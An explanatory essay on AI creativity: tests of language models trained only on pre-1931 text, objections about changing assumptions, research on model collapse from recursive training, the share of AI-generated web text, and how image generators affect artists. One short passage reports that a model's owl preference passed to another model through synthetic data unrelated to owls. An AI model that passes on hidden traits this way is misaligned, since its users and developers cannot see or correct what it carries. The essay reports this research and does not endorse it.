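Researchers can also test discovery by training a language model only on text from before a certain date, then asking it for something people discovered later. They already know the answer, so they can check for it without waiting for a new breakthrough. The largest such model described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931.

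They suggest testing whether models like talkie can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Turing described in 1936. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The tests so far are more modest. In one, Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. They scored it in bits per byte, where a byte is about one letter. A score of 1 means that the model gave each successive letter a probability of about one half, and higher scores mean that the text was less predictable to the model. Scores rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The test doesn't show whether the model can invent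 anything.

A programming test came closer. Researchers showed each model a few short programs in Python, a language created about sixty years after the cutoff, and asked it to write another. The model had 100 attempts at each problem and got credit if any worked. Models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though the larger ones improved slowly. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

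The prompt for the best answer included a program that encodes text by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote one that decodes it by shifting each letter five places back. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse operations. They may be right, but the answer differs from the example by one character, a minus sign instead of a plus. A model that copied the example with small random changes might also find it within 100 attempts.

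A success would mean little if later knowledge had leaked into the training data. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions a language model of nineteenth-century London that sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google".

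Teaching the model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during this training, and talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A smaller version wrote in listicles after the training. For their model, TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words. Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked.

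The other difficulty is that these models are weak. Michael Hla's GPT-1900, from the project *Machina Mirabilis*, learned from text up to 1900, five years before Einstein published special relativity. A fair test would describe the experiments that puzzled physicists at the time and ask the model to explain them. But its scores on ordinary questions, which Luo and colleagues report alongside those of other models, leave little reason to expect a good explanation:

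| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | School science, easier | School science, harder | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

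The last column shows how often a model picked the most plausible continuation of a description. Nearly all the questions in these tests have four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25 percent. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder science questions. Some questions may be unfair to historical models because they involve knowledge from after their period. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and a similar modern model shrank by about half.

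If GPT-1900 failed to discover relativity, that would be weak evidence about what stronger models can do. Building a much stronger model without modern text is difficult because old books and newspapers have to be scanned, and the scanned text is full of errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on text from standard scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 percent. The team estimates that enough historical text exists to build a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than the models that solved problems in 2026.

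### Deriving consequences and changing assumptions

The AI researcher Tom Zahavy raises an objection that would apply even to a much stronger model. *LLMs Can't Jump* and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, his two essays from 2026, distinguish deriving the consequences of a set of assumptions from changing the assumptions. A physicist could spend a lifetime calculating the orbits of planets from Newton's laws without arriving at general relativity, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time instead of a force. Einstein had to start from different assumptions. Changing the assumptions in this way is close to what Boden calls transformational creativity.

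The proofs of 2026 don't refute this objection. Lean accepts a proof only if it follows from axioms fixed in advance, so a proof that passes can't have changed them. For the same reason, proving theorems is a poor test of whether a model could change assumptions if a task required it.

AI models made researchers give up the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption many of them had used, by finding an algorithm faster than the hypothesis allows. The proof that the algorithm works follows from the existing axioms. Einstein's situation was different because he had no proof that Newton's theory was false, and he also had to supply a replacement.

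But Zahavy's distinction puts nearly all human mathematics in the same category as the AI proofs, because mathematicians rarely change their axioms. They are more often original when they invent new objects, such as the strange code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, or notice that ideas from distant fields fit together. If inventing such objects counts as originality in people, it should count in models too, even though it falls short of what Einstein did.

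Scientists can also test new assumptions, though this takes longer than checking a proof. General relativity, for example, explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory had not. In principle, developers could reward a model for assumptions whose predictions match observations. But the model would first need to propose promising assumptions, and each experiment might take months.

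Fortnow still expects a limit within mathematics. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that the P versus NP problem needs "new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own". This is the question of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next. If AI solved the problem, that would show he was wrong about new techniques, but it would not answer Zahavy, because the solution would still follow from the existing axioms.

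## What happens when generators are trained on generated work?

A generator can produce new work and still be a poor source of training data for the next one. Its outputs usually include fewer rare things than the examples it learned from, and they add some new mistakes. If each generator trains on the previous one's outputs, these losses and mistakes can build up, which is called model collapse. The critics' prediction that generators will degrade depends on this process.

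### How rare examples disappear

Suppose a generator trains on 100 pictures, two of which are woodcuts, and learns to make woodcuts exactly 2 percent of the time. If it then produces 100 pictures to train the next generator, there is a 13 percent chance (0.98^100) that none of them is a woodcut, which would leave that generator and all later ones with no woodcuts to learn from. If the 100 pictures include one woodcut, the chance that the following round has none is 37 percent. The number of woodcuts can also rise by chance, but it can fall again in later rounds, and it can't recover once it reaches zero.

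Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that if this continues long enough, and each generator is trained only on the latest batch, all the pictures will be of one kind. Each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the woodcuts would have a 2 percent chance. Rarer things tend to disappear sooner. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

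This happens even if every generator learns the proportions perfectly, which real generators don't. Some cannot represent their training data accurately. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters of numbers will put many of its outputs in the empty space between them. Training may also fail to find the best parameters. The next generator then learns these errors as part of its data and adds its own. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which rare cases begin to disappear, from late collapse, in which the outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less.

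### A bell curve refitted a hundred times

The losses are easier to calculate if each "picture" is a single number drawn from a bell curve. The generator is also a bell curve, with the same average and variance as its 100 training numbers. (Variance is the average squared distance from the average.) The next generator trains on 100 numbers drawn from that curve.

The program doesn't know the true average, so it measures the variance around the average of its own 100 numbers. That average sits in the middle of those particular numbers, which makes the variance come out slightly too small. With *n* numbers, the expected result is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, or 99 percent when *n* is 100. If each new batch replaces the previous one, the same loss recurs every time:

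expected variance after *t* generations = 0.99^*t* of the original

Now suppose the program keeps all the earlier numbers and adds each new batch to them. The third generation trains on 300 numbers, and the newest 100 are only a third of the total. Their random error therefore shifts the overall average by only a third as much. Variance depends on squared distances, so the loss is a ninth of 1 percent. The expected variance becomes

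(1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/4) × (1 − 0.01/9) × …

which follows from a more general formula in Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. The two procedures soon give very different results:

| Generation | Expected variance if new data replace old | Expected variance if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 98.6% |
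| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |

If each generation's data replaces the last, the variance falls towards zero. If all the data is kept, the variance settles at about 98.4 percent of its original value, because the successive losses of about 1, 1/4, 1/9 percent and so on never total more than about 1.64 percent. By the hundredth generation, 99 percent of the training numbers are generated, but the original 100 and the early batches still keep the curve from narrowing much.

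The 36.6 percent is an average over many runs, and a few unusually high results pull it up. A typical run ends at about 13 percent. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance would remove the average loss, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run would still eventually shrink to zero.

Suresh and colleagues found that this takes roughly *n* generations when each generation has *n* numbers. With a million numbers per generation, it would take about a million generations, far more than anyone will train. Random sampling alone is therefore a minor danger for common things in a very large collection, but it matters more for a style with only a few dozen examples. Errors in fitting, and any bias in which outputs go into the next training set, can do damage much faster.

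### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a generated dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

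The researchers measured the models by their perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. The later models therefore still learned something about Wikipedia, but their text could be very strange. After a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

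When each round of training included a random 10 percent of the original articles, the models got only slightly worse. The experiment may also have exaggerated the danger because the models produced their text by searching for likely continuations, which removes unusual wording before the next model trains.

The best-known experiments with images are in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023). In the three arrangements described in Rice University's *Breaking MAD*, each generator trained on generated pictures alone, on generated pictures and a fixed set of real ones, or on generated pictures and a new set of real ones each time. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the arrangement with new real pictures avoided degradation.

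Porres and Gomez-Villa had such results in mind when they argued that an archive of old human work would not be enough. But the result for the fixed set of real pictures is open to dispute. In one experiment, the team trained a generator called StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and kept adding generated pictures to the real ones. They concluded that the real photographs only delayed an inevitable decline. Others looked at the same graph and saw the error level off at a fairly low value.

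### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues disputed that graph. They pointed out that most earlier experiments threw away old data at each step, while real training sets have grown. Meta, for example, trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

They trained small language models from scratch on short stories for young children. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old stories or was added to them. The table gives the error on stories held back from training. An error of 1.82 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 16 percent, and an error of 2.91 means about 5 percent.

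| Model and how it chose tokens | First model | Fourth, all data kept | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, normal randomness | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, low randomness | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, normal randomness | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

The models that kept all the data even improved slightly. They had more text to train on, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the fourth GPT-2 model on an equally large collection of entirely generated text, its error was 2.18, still worse than the first model's.

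GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories in this experiment. The stories still protected the later models, presumably because they came from outside the loop and were better than anything the small models could write. This is a reason to doubt that the outside information a generator needs must come directly from people.

Results were less consistent for other kinds of generator. A diffusion model that proposed shapes for drug molecules got much worse in the first round of training when generated data replaced the old data, then hardly changed. It stayed about as good as before if the old data was kept. An older type of image generator, trained on photographs of faces, ended up producing practically the same face every time when its data was replaced. Keeping the old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces, although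 the model could still reconstruct a photograph of someone wearing them.

Some of the disagreement about collapse comes from different definitions of the word. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a series of models avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit. The bell curve whose variance settles at 98.4 percent meets that standard, but it fails the one used by Turgeman and Tirer, who require the model to approach the true distribution. Other researchers use the word for outputs that shrink to a few types, for outputs that become uniform, or for flaws that grow from one generation to the next. A generator's average error could stay below a limit even if an artist's style disappeared from its range, a loss that would still matter to the artist.

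*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that results also depend on how good the first generator is, how much real data remains and how fast the training set grows. Nearly all of these experiments train a model on its own output, while the web contains the output of many companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) observes that few studies have looked at the long-term effects of models training on each other's output.

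### Mixing in new real data

On the actual web, people keep adding new work, but developers can't reliably tell it from generated work. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this situation for bell curves. In each round of their setup, a program adds a batch that mixes real and generated examples, keeps everything from earlier rounds, and trains on the whole collection without knowing which examples are real.

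They found an exact condition for the model to approach the truth. For each round, take

(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole collection)

and add up the results over all rounds. The model approaches the truth if this sum grows without limit, and otherwise it doesn't.

If the batches are all the same size, the new batch's share of the collection falls roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, even if each is multiplied by 0.01, so a constant 1 percent of real data in each batch is enough. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly, for example in proportion to 1 over the logarithm of the round number. If it shrinks in proportion to 1 over the round number itself, the sum becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which has a limit, and the model never fully recovers. Even then, its error stays bounded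 because the early data remain in the collection.

"Enough" here means enough given unlimited time. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the estimated average falls about as fast as it would with only real data. Above half, it falls much more slowly. When 90 percent of each batch is generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. At 99 percent, it takes about 10^15 times as much, which is unattainable in practice. At such high shares, the error also rises for a while before it starts to fall. Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that collapse is generally considered irreversible, but in this model new real data eventually reverses the damage.

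A small experiment with diffusion models mostly matched the theory. Turgeman and Tirer began with 5,000 real pictures from CIFAR-10 and added 5,000 more in each round. They scored the outputs by FID, which measures how far the features of generated pictures, as a group, are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The first model scored 33.8. Once the collection had grown to 15,000, the score was 13.9 if all the new pictures were real, 17.1 if a quarter of them were generated and 27.0 if three quarters were. When all the new pictures were generated, the score got worse and ended at 39.7. Contrary to the theory, the improvement stopped after some rounds when the generated share was large. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be the cause.

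*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more human data is needed than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion is not enough. The two papers use different mathematical models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Turgeman and Tirer's result depends heavily on their assumption that the program never discards anything.

### What repeated training does to diffusion models

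Diffusion models have another source of error. They generate a picture by removing noise, but the calculation becomes unstable as the noise approaches zero, so they usually stop slightly early and leave a trace of noise. The trace is too faint to matter in one picture, but a generator trained on such pictures reproduces it and adds another.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) works out what happens if every generator trains on a fixed mixture of new real pictures and pictures from the previous generator. It assumes that learning is perfect apart from the smoothing in each round. The outputs then settle into a stable mixture. If half of the training data is real each time, half of the final mixture has been through one round of smoothing, a quarter through two, an eighth through three, and so on. If the real share is *r*, the average number of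 rounds is 1/*r*, so 10 percent real data gives an average of ten rounds.

Smoothing removes fine distinctions before broad ones. Two similar but separate types of picture can merge into one while the overall average and spread hardly change. If the share of real data goes to zero, the outputs eventually turn into pure noise. In theory, the error no longer builds up if each new generator stops a little closer to zero noise than the last.

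Khelifa and colleagues' result concerns how realistic the outputs are, but repeated training may also make them less original. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the decline of diffusion models as a shift from generalising to memorising. This fits the earlier finding that diffusion models copy when trained on few distinct pictures. Generated collections become less varied with each round, so a generator trained on a large one may behave as if it had trained on a small one. Its outputs could then look good and still be copies of earlier generated pictures.

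Some losses don't show up when outputs are counted by category. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained a generator on small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and disturbed some of the generated pictures between rounds. After six rounds, a program still classified more than a fifth of the outputs as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Other items had changed enough that the program counted them as bags instead.

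### Do people post only the better pictures?

A common reply to warnings about collapse is that the web doesn't receive a random sample of generated pictures. People make many, delete the failures and post the ones they like. The next generator therefore trains on pictures that are better than the last one's average output.

This is probably right about quality. People can spot a hand with six fingers even if the generator that drew it can't avoid making more, so their choices add outside information to the training data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that outside information has prevented degradation in experiments, whether it came from new real data or from a verifier that selected generated examples. People are less likely to notice the faulty shadows that worried Porres and Gomez-Villa.

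Whether selection reduces or increases variety depends on what people like. Suppose that, in the bell curve example, people throw away the 10 percent of numbers furthest from the average in each generation because they look odd. The variance then falls by 38 percent in one generation, compared with 1 percent from sampling 100 numbers at random. If people instead throw away the most ordinary 10 percent, the variance rises by 11 percent. Even mild selection can therefore change variety much more than chance does.

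The experiments so far have mainly tested selection for typical outputs. Alemohammad and colleagues used generator settings that trade variety for quality. According to Progressive Charlestown's *Synthetic Data Could Lead To "Model Collapse"* (2024), quality then lasted for more generations but variety fell even faster. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had similar results with stories generated at low randomness. Low randomness means choosing likelier tokens, which usually makes a single story more coherent, but after ten rounds of replacement the error was 9.85, compared with 2.91 at normal randomness. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which filtering pictures by comparing them with local examples mostly removed types that were rare overall.

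None of these experiments measured what people post. Someone who shares pictures for attention has a reason to choose a surprising one, while a company illustrating a web page may want something conventional. The claim that selection protects quality is reasonable, but selection could also make the loss of variety worse. Existing experiments give more reason to expect that than the opposite.

### How much of the web is generated?

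The best estimate of how much web text is AI-generated comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, an archive that many developers use for training data. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in the latest collection contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

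The text is unevenly spread:

| Type of page, August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most prominent sites, judged by links from other sites | 11.6% |
| On the least prominent sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites account for most of the growth in generated text. About four fifths of the increase since late 2021 came from the less prominent 99 percent of sites, which hold about 70 percent of the pages. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less generated text than the overall figure suggests, but would also miss many unusual pages that people wrote.

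These figures depend on programs that detect generated text, which make many mistakes. The main one caught only about 36 percent of generated text in languages other than English. Among pages collected before 2022, when there was hardly any generated text to find, it wrongly flagged 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues used the old pages to measure such false alarms and corrected their estimates for them. Their count also includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, which may still contain new human ideas.

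The 24 percent estimate can't go straight into Turgeman and Tirer's formula, because the formula uses the generated share of newly added data, while the estimate covers all pages online at the time, many of them old. The share among new pages is probably higher. Visokay and colleagues cite a study by the marketing company Graphite, which found that the generated share of new English-language articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. A stable share below 100 percent would meet the condition for avoiding collapse, though progress could still be slow if the share were above half. The study covers only text, not images.

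### Training on generated data on purpose

Synthetic data does not always do harm, and developers sometimes make it deliberately. TinyStories, the collection of children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, contains about 470 million tokens of simple English. A stronger model wrote the stories, and language models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn from them to write coherent sentences. Ordinary web text is harder for such small models to learn from because it covers far more subjects and vocabulary than they can handle.

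Training on a better model's output differs from training in a closed loop. Checking can also improve the data. For example, a language model can train on its own proofs after a program has verified them, but pictures and stories are harder to check.

A generator's bad outputs can be useful too. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* trains a second version of a diffusion model on the first one's outputs, then steers the first away from the second. The extra training exaggerates the model's faults, which makes it clearer what to avoid. The paper reports that this fully prevented degradation in a training loop with only a fixed set of real data, and that earlier methods had only slowed it.

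Synthetic data can reduce variety, as it did when Olmo 3 was trained on other models' answers. It can also carry traits that nobody intended to pass on. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce data unrelated to owls. Another copy of the original model acquired the same preference after training on that data. The effect did not appear when the two models had different origins. The experiment didn't test aesthetic preferences, but if they can spread in the same way, removing every picture in an overused style from the training data would not necessarily stop later generators from favouring that style.

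### Has this happened to any generator in use?

No generator in public use is known to have collapsed from training on generated work. Turgeman and Tirer note that generators have continued to improve dramatically. Over the same period, generated text spread to about a quarter of web pages. The experiments with the worst results are also the least like commercial practice. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a review, treats training a model only on its own outputs as a worst case that is not typical of real applications. Developers can keep their old data, add new data, and filter or check what they generate.

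The record so far is good evidence that the amount of generated work now on the web doesn't quickly ruin new generators, but weaker evidence that nothing has been lost. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is generated, and a general quality score could rise while a few rare styles disappeared. The sameness of today's generated stories doesn't prove collapse either, since tuning can make stories alike without it. A more direct test would give successive versions of a generator the same requests for uncommon styles and compare the range of their pictures with that of a fixed collection of human examples.

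## Are people making less art because of AI, and would generators suffer?

It is easy to confuse how much art people make with how much they post publicly, how much they sell, and how much developers can use for training. An illustrator might draw ten pictures a month, post six, sell two, and let nobody train on any of them. If she stops posting but keeps drawing at the same rate, anyone measuring her output by her posts would wrongly conclude that she had stopped making art.

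Nobody counts all the art that people make. Art websites do record every upload, so most of the good evidence is about posting.

### Posting on art websites

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style, launched on 3 October 2022. By November, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv came from generators, but only 4 percent of new comics did. A comic's characters need to look the same in every panel, and generators of the time were bad at keeping them consistent.

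Artists also post more or less for reasons unrelated to the generator, so counting posts before and after its launch is not enough to measure its effect. The upload counts by Porres and Gomez-Villa have this weakness. Kim and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar but less affected one. Suppose illustrators went from 100 posts a month to 80, while comic artists went from 100 to 90. If whatever discouraged the comic artists discouraged the illustrators equally, the illustrators would have posted 90 pictures without the generator. The generator's effect is then the drop from 90 to 80, or 11 percent, instead of 20 percent.

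The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the generator. They did so on Pixiv in the months before the launch, which supports the assumption. If the generator also discouraged comic artists a little, the method understates its effect on illustrators.

Illustrators' posts fell by an estimated 10.1 percent over the six months to March 2023, with a statistical error range of roughly 5 to 15 percent. Illustrators whose posts mostly linked to sites where they could earn money cut back by 14.3 percent, and the others by 9.4 percent. The fall was disproportionately large among the most productive 1 percent, so studies that look only at prominent artists may exaggerate the general decline.

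Competition seems to be part of the reason illustrators cut back. Their illustrations received fewer bookmarks after the launch, and they cut back more if the franchise they usually drew had attracted many generated pictures. The most exposed 15 percent of illustrators avoided tags that were common on generated pictures and drew characters from more franchises. This slightly supports Brinkhof's prediction that artists will move towards what generators don't do, although drawing other franchises changes an artist's subject rather than their style.

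### Making less or hiding more?

DeviantArt, another large art site, added an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022 and made members' works available for training it by default. Artists protested, and the site reversed the default two days later. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists on the site with 559 who made jewellery, dolls and other crafts by hand, leaving out anyone who used AI. Between the launch and the end of 2023, the digital artists posted 21 percent fewer works a month relative to the craft artists.

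A different statistical method estimated the fall at 12 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The craft artists also posted slightly more after the launch. If DreamUp caused that, perhaps by giving them ideas, part of the 21 percent reflects their increase rather than a decline among digital artists.

Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also had professional accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted about 24 percent less on DeviantArt but only 6 percent less on Instagram, and the Instagram drop could easily be chance. If they had been making much less art, their posts should have fallen sharply on both sites. Lin concludes that they were withholding work from DeviantArt because they objected to its use in training. That seems the most likely explanation, although the Instagram estimate is imprecise, and the true fall there could be as large as about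 18 percent.

Photographers had reacted similarly before image generators were well known. In August 2020 the free photography site Unsplash released data on 25,000 nature pictures for commercial uses, including AI training. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared contributors whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures were not. Contributors with pictures in the release left the site at a higher rate, and those who stayed uploaded about 40 percent fewer pictures a month. Their activity on Instagram did not change. People with several pictures in the release reacted almost twice as strongly as people with one.

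Peukert and colleagues roughly estimate that releasing the whole catalogue on the same terms would have halved the flow of new pictures. The average contributor might have reacted less to such a release, because professionals and successful photographers reacted most to the actual one, which contained only pictures that the site's editors had selected.

Websites can also encourage artists to post. Compass Lexecon's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026) summarises Huang, Fu and Ghose's study of two Chinese sites. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned generated art. The researchers attribute both changes more to what each policy signalled about AI than to the generator's features or the enforcement of the ban. If so, a site's policy can change how much art is publicly visible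 without much change in how much people make.

### Sales and jobs

The clearest evidence of lost sales comes from a marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists buy. In December 2022 it began to accept generated images, except those of real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) therefore compares search terms such as "tennis ball" with brand names such as Starbucks.

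Where the marketplace allowed AI, the number of artists selling work made without it fell by about 23 percent. The total number of new images rose by 78 percent and total sales by 39 percent, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially. In niche subjects, generated images almost completely replaced those made without AI. The data can't show whether the artists who left are still making pictures and selling them elsewhere.

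Buyers got 28 to 35 percent more variety, depending on the measure. Variety here means how much new images differ from earlier ones for the same search term, so an unusual picture of a tennis ball would score well even if its style were old. The quality of the remaining human-made images also rose, and Goldberg suggests in Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that the artists who left were probably the weaker ones.

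The evidence from commissioned art is more encouraging. Days after NovelAI's launch, hackers released its model, and people in China, who had had little access to image generators, could use it for free. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) uses 197,068 orders from a Chinese commissioning site to compare anime character portraits with wallpaper images, which the model was not built to make. It reports that the average price of the portraits fell by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent.

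These figures don't fit together as ordinary percentages, since 36 percent of the old price on 221 percent of the old orders would bring in only about 80 percent of the old revenue. They fit if they are changes in logarithms, which economists often use. In that case, prices fell by about 47 percent, orders rose by about 235 percent and revenue rose by about 75 percent. The extra orders were mostly cheap personal ones, and artists who had joined the site before the leak received 97 percent of all orders. Some of them probably used the leaked model, so the rise in orders does not necessarily mean that artists drew more by hand.

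*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023) reports that freelancers in the most affected occupations on a large online job site got less work and earned less after ChatGPT appeared. It reports similar effects after the release of image generators.

National statistics show no such fall for artists as a whole. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) compares artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024 by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, also by Makridis, gives composers and music directors an exposure score of about 0.70 and dancers about 0.04. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not clearly fall relative to the others. Some estimates show weaker employment growth in 2023, but hours worked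 rose from 2022 onwards.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the scores concern language models, so they may not reflect how image generators affected illustrators. Average earnings could also hold up because badly paid artists left the occupation. Makridis calls the results "somewhat positive" in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), and warns that they cover only the early days of the technology.

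Visual artists describe their own situation much more negatively. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered, 54 percent said that generative AI had reduced their income, and 90 percent said that it had reduced their opportunities to earn income. One respondent was planning to leave art for a PhD in another field.

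The researchers recruited largely through artists' social networks and told people the survey was about AI's effects on their work. This probably attracted people with a grievance, as the researchers acknowledge. Even so, the survey and the national statistics could both be right, because the survey is more recent and covers only visual artists, while Makridis's figures also include actors, dancers and musicians.

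### More people and more pictures

While many established illustrators posted less, new people kept arriving on Pixiv. Kim and colleagues counted illustrators who first posted after NovelAI's launch, and classed them as AI users if generators made more than half of their pictures:

| Illustrators on Pixiv | Number of people | Average posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Already posting before the launch | 674,668 | 1.56 |
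| New, mostly using AI | 23,145 | 15.31 |
| New, mostly not using AI | 109,495 | 3.09 |

Newcomers who mostly worked without AI outnumbered the AI users by nearly five to one, but the AI users posted more pictures in total, about 690,000 compared with 560,000.

Another study of Pixiv, by Wei and Tyson, found that AI led to 50 percent more new artworks and 4.3 percent fewer new creators of human-made art. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), who cite that study in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, found much less change on Reddit. In 57 art communities there, less than 0.5 percent of image posts up to the end of 2023 were described as AI-generated by the poster or suspected of it by commenters. That count misses generated pictures that nobody admitted to or noticed.

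Existing artists can also produce more by using generators. On DeviantArt, those who took up AI posted 55 to 60 percent more than before. Zhou and colleagues found that adopters elsewhere contributed more new subjects as a group, mainly because they made more pictures. Few established artists have taken up generators, at least openly. Fewer than 0.5 percent of those on Pixiv switched to posting mostly generated work, though others may have used a generator for sketches. Of the professionals surveyed by Jiang and colleagues, 85 percent never use generative AI in their work.

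The posting studies therefore support a narrower claim than the critics' third premise. Established artists who don't use AI have posted less in the genres and on the sites where generators compete with them or train on their work. Whether people make less art overall is still unknown, and the number of pictures people put online has gone up.

### How much existing work is there to train on?

A modest fall in posting is unlikely to make generators worse by itself, because the old pictures remain available. Pixiv receives more than 20,000 posts a day, or about 7.3 million a year. A 10 percent fall would mean 730,000 fewer pictures a year, which is about 0.4 percent of the artworks that Ren and colleagues estimate were already in Stable Diffusion's training data.

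The human share of new pictures matters for model collapse, but artists' withdrawal has barely changed that share so far. Generators made 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv in November 2022. They would still have made about 20 percent if human illustrators there had not cut back at all, so nearly all of the change came from the addition of generated pictures.

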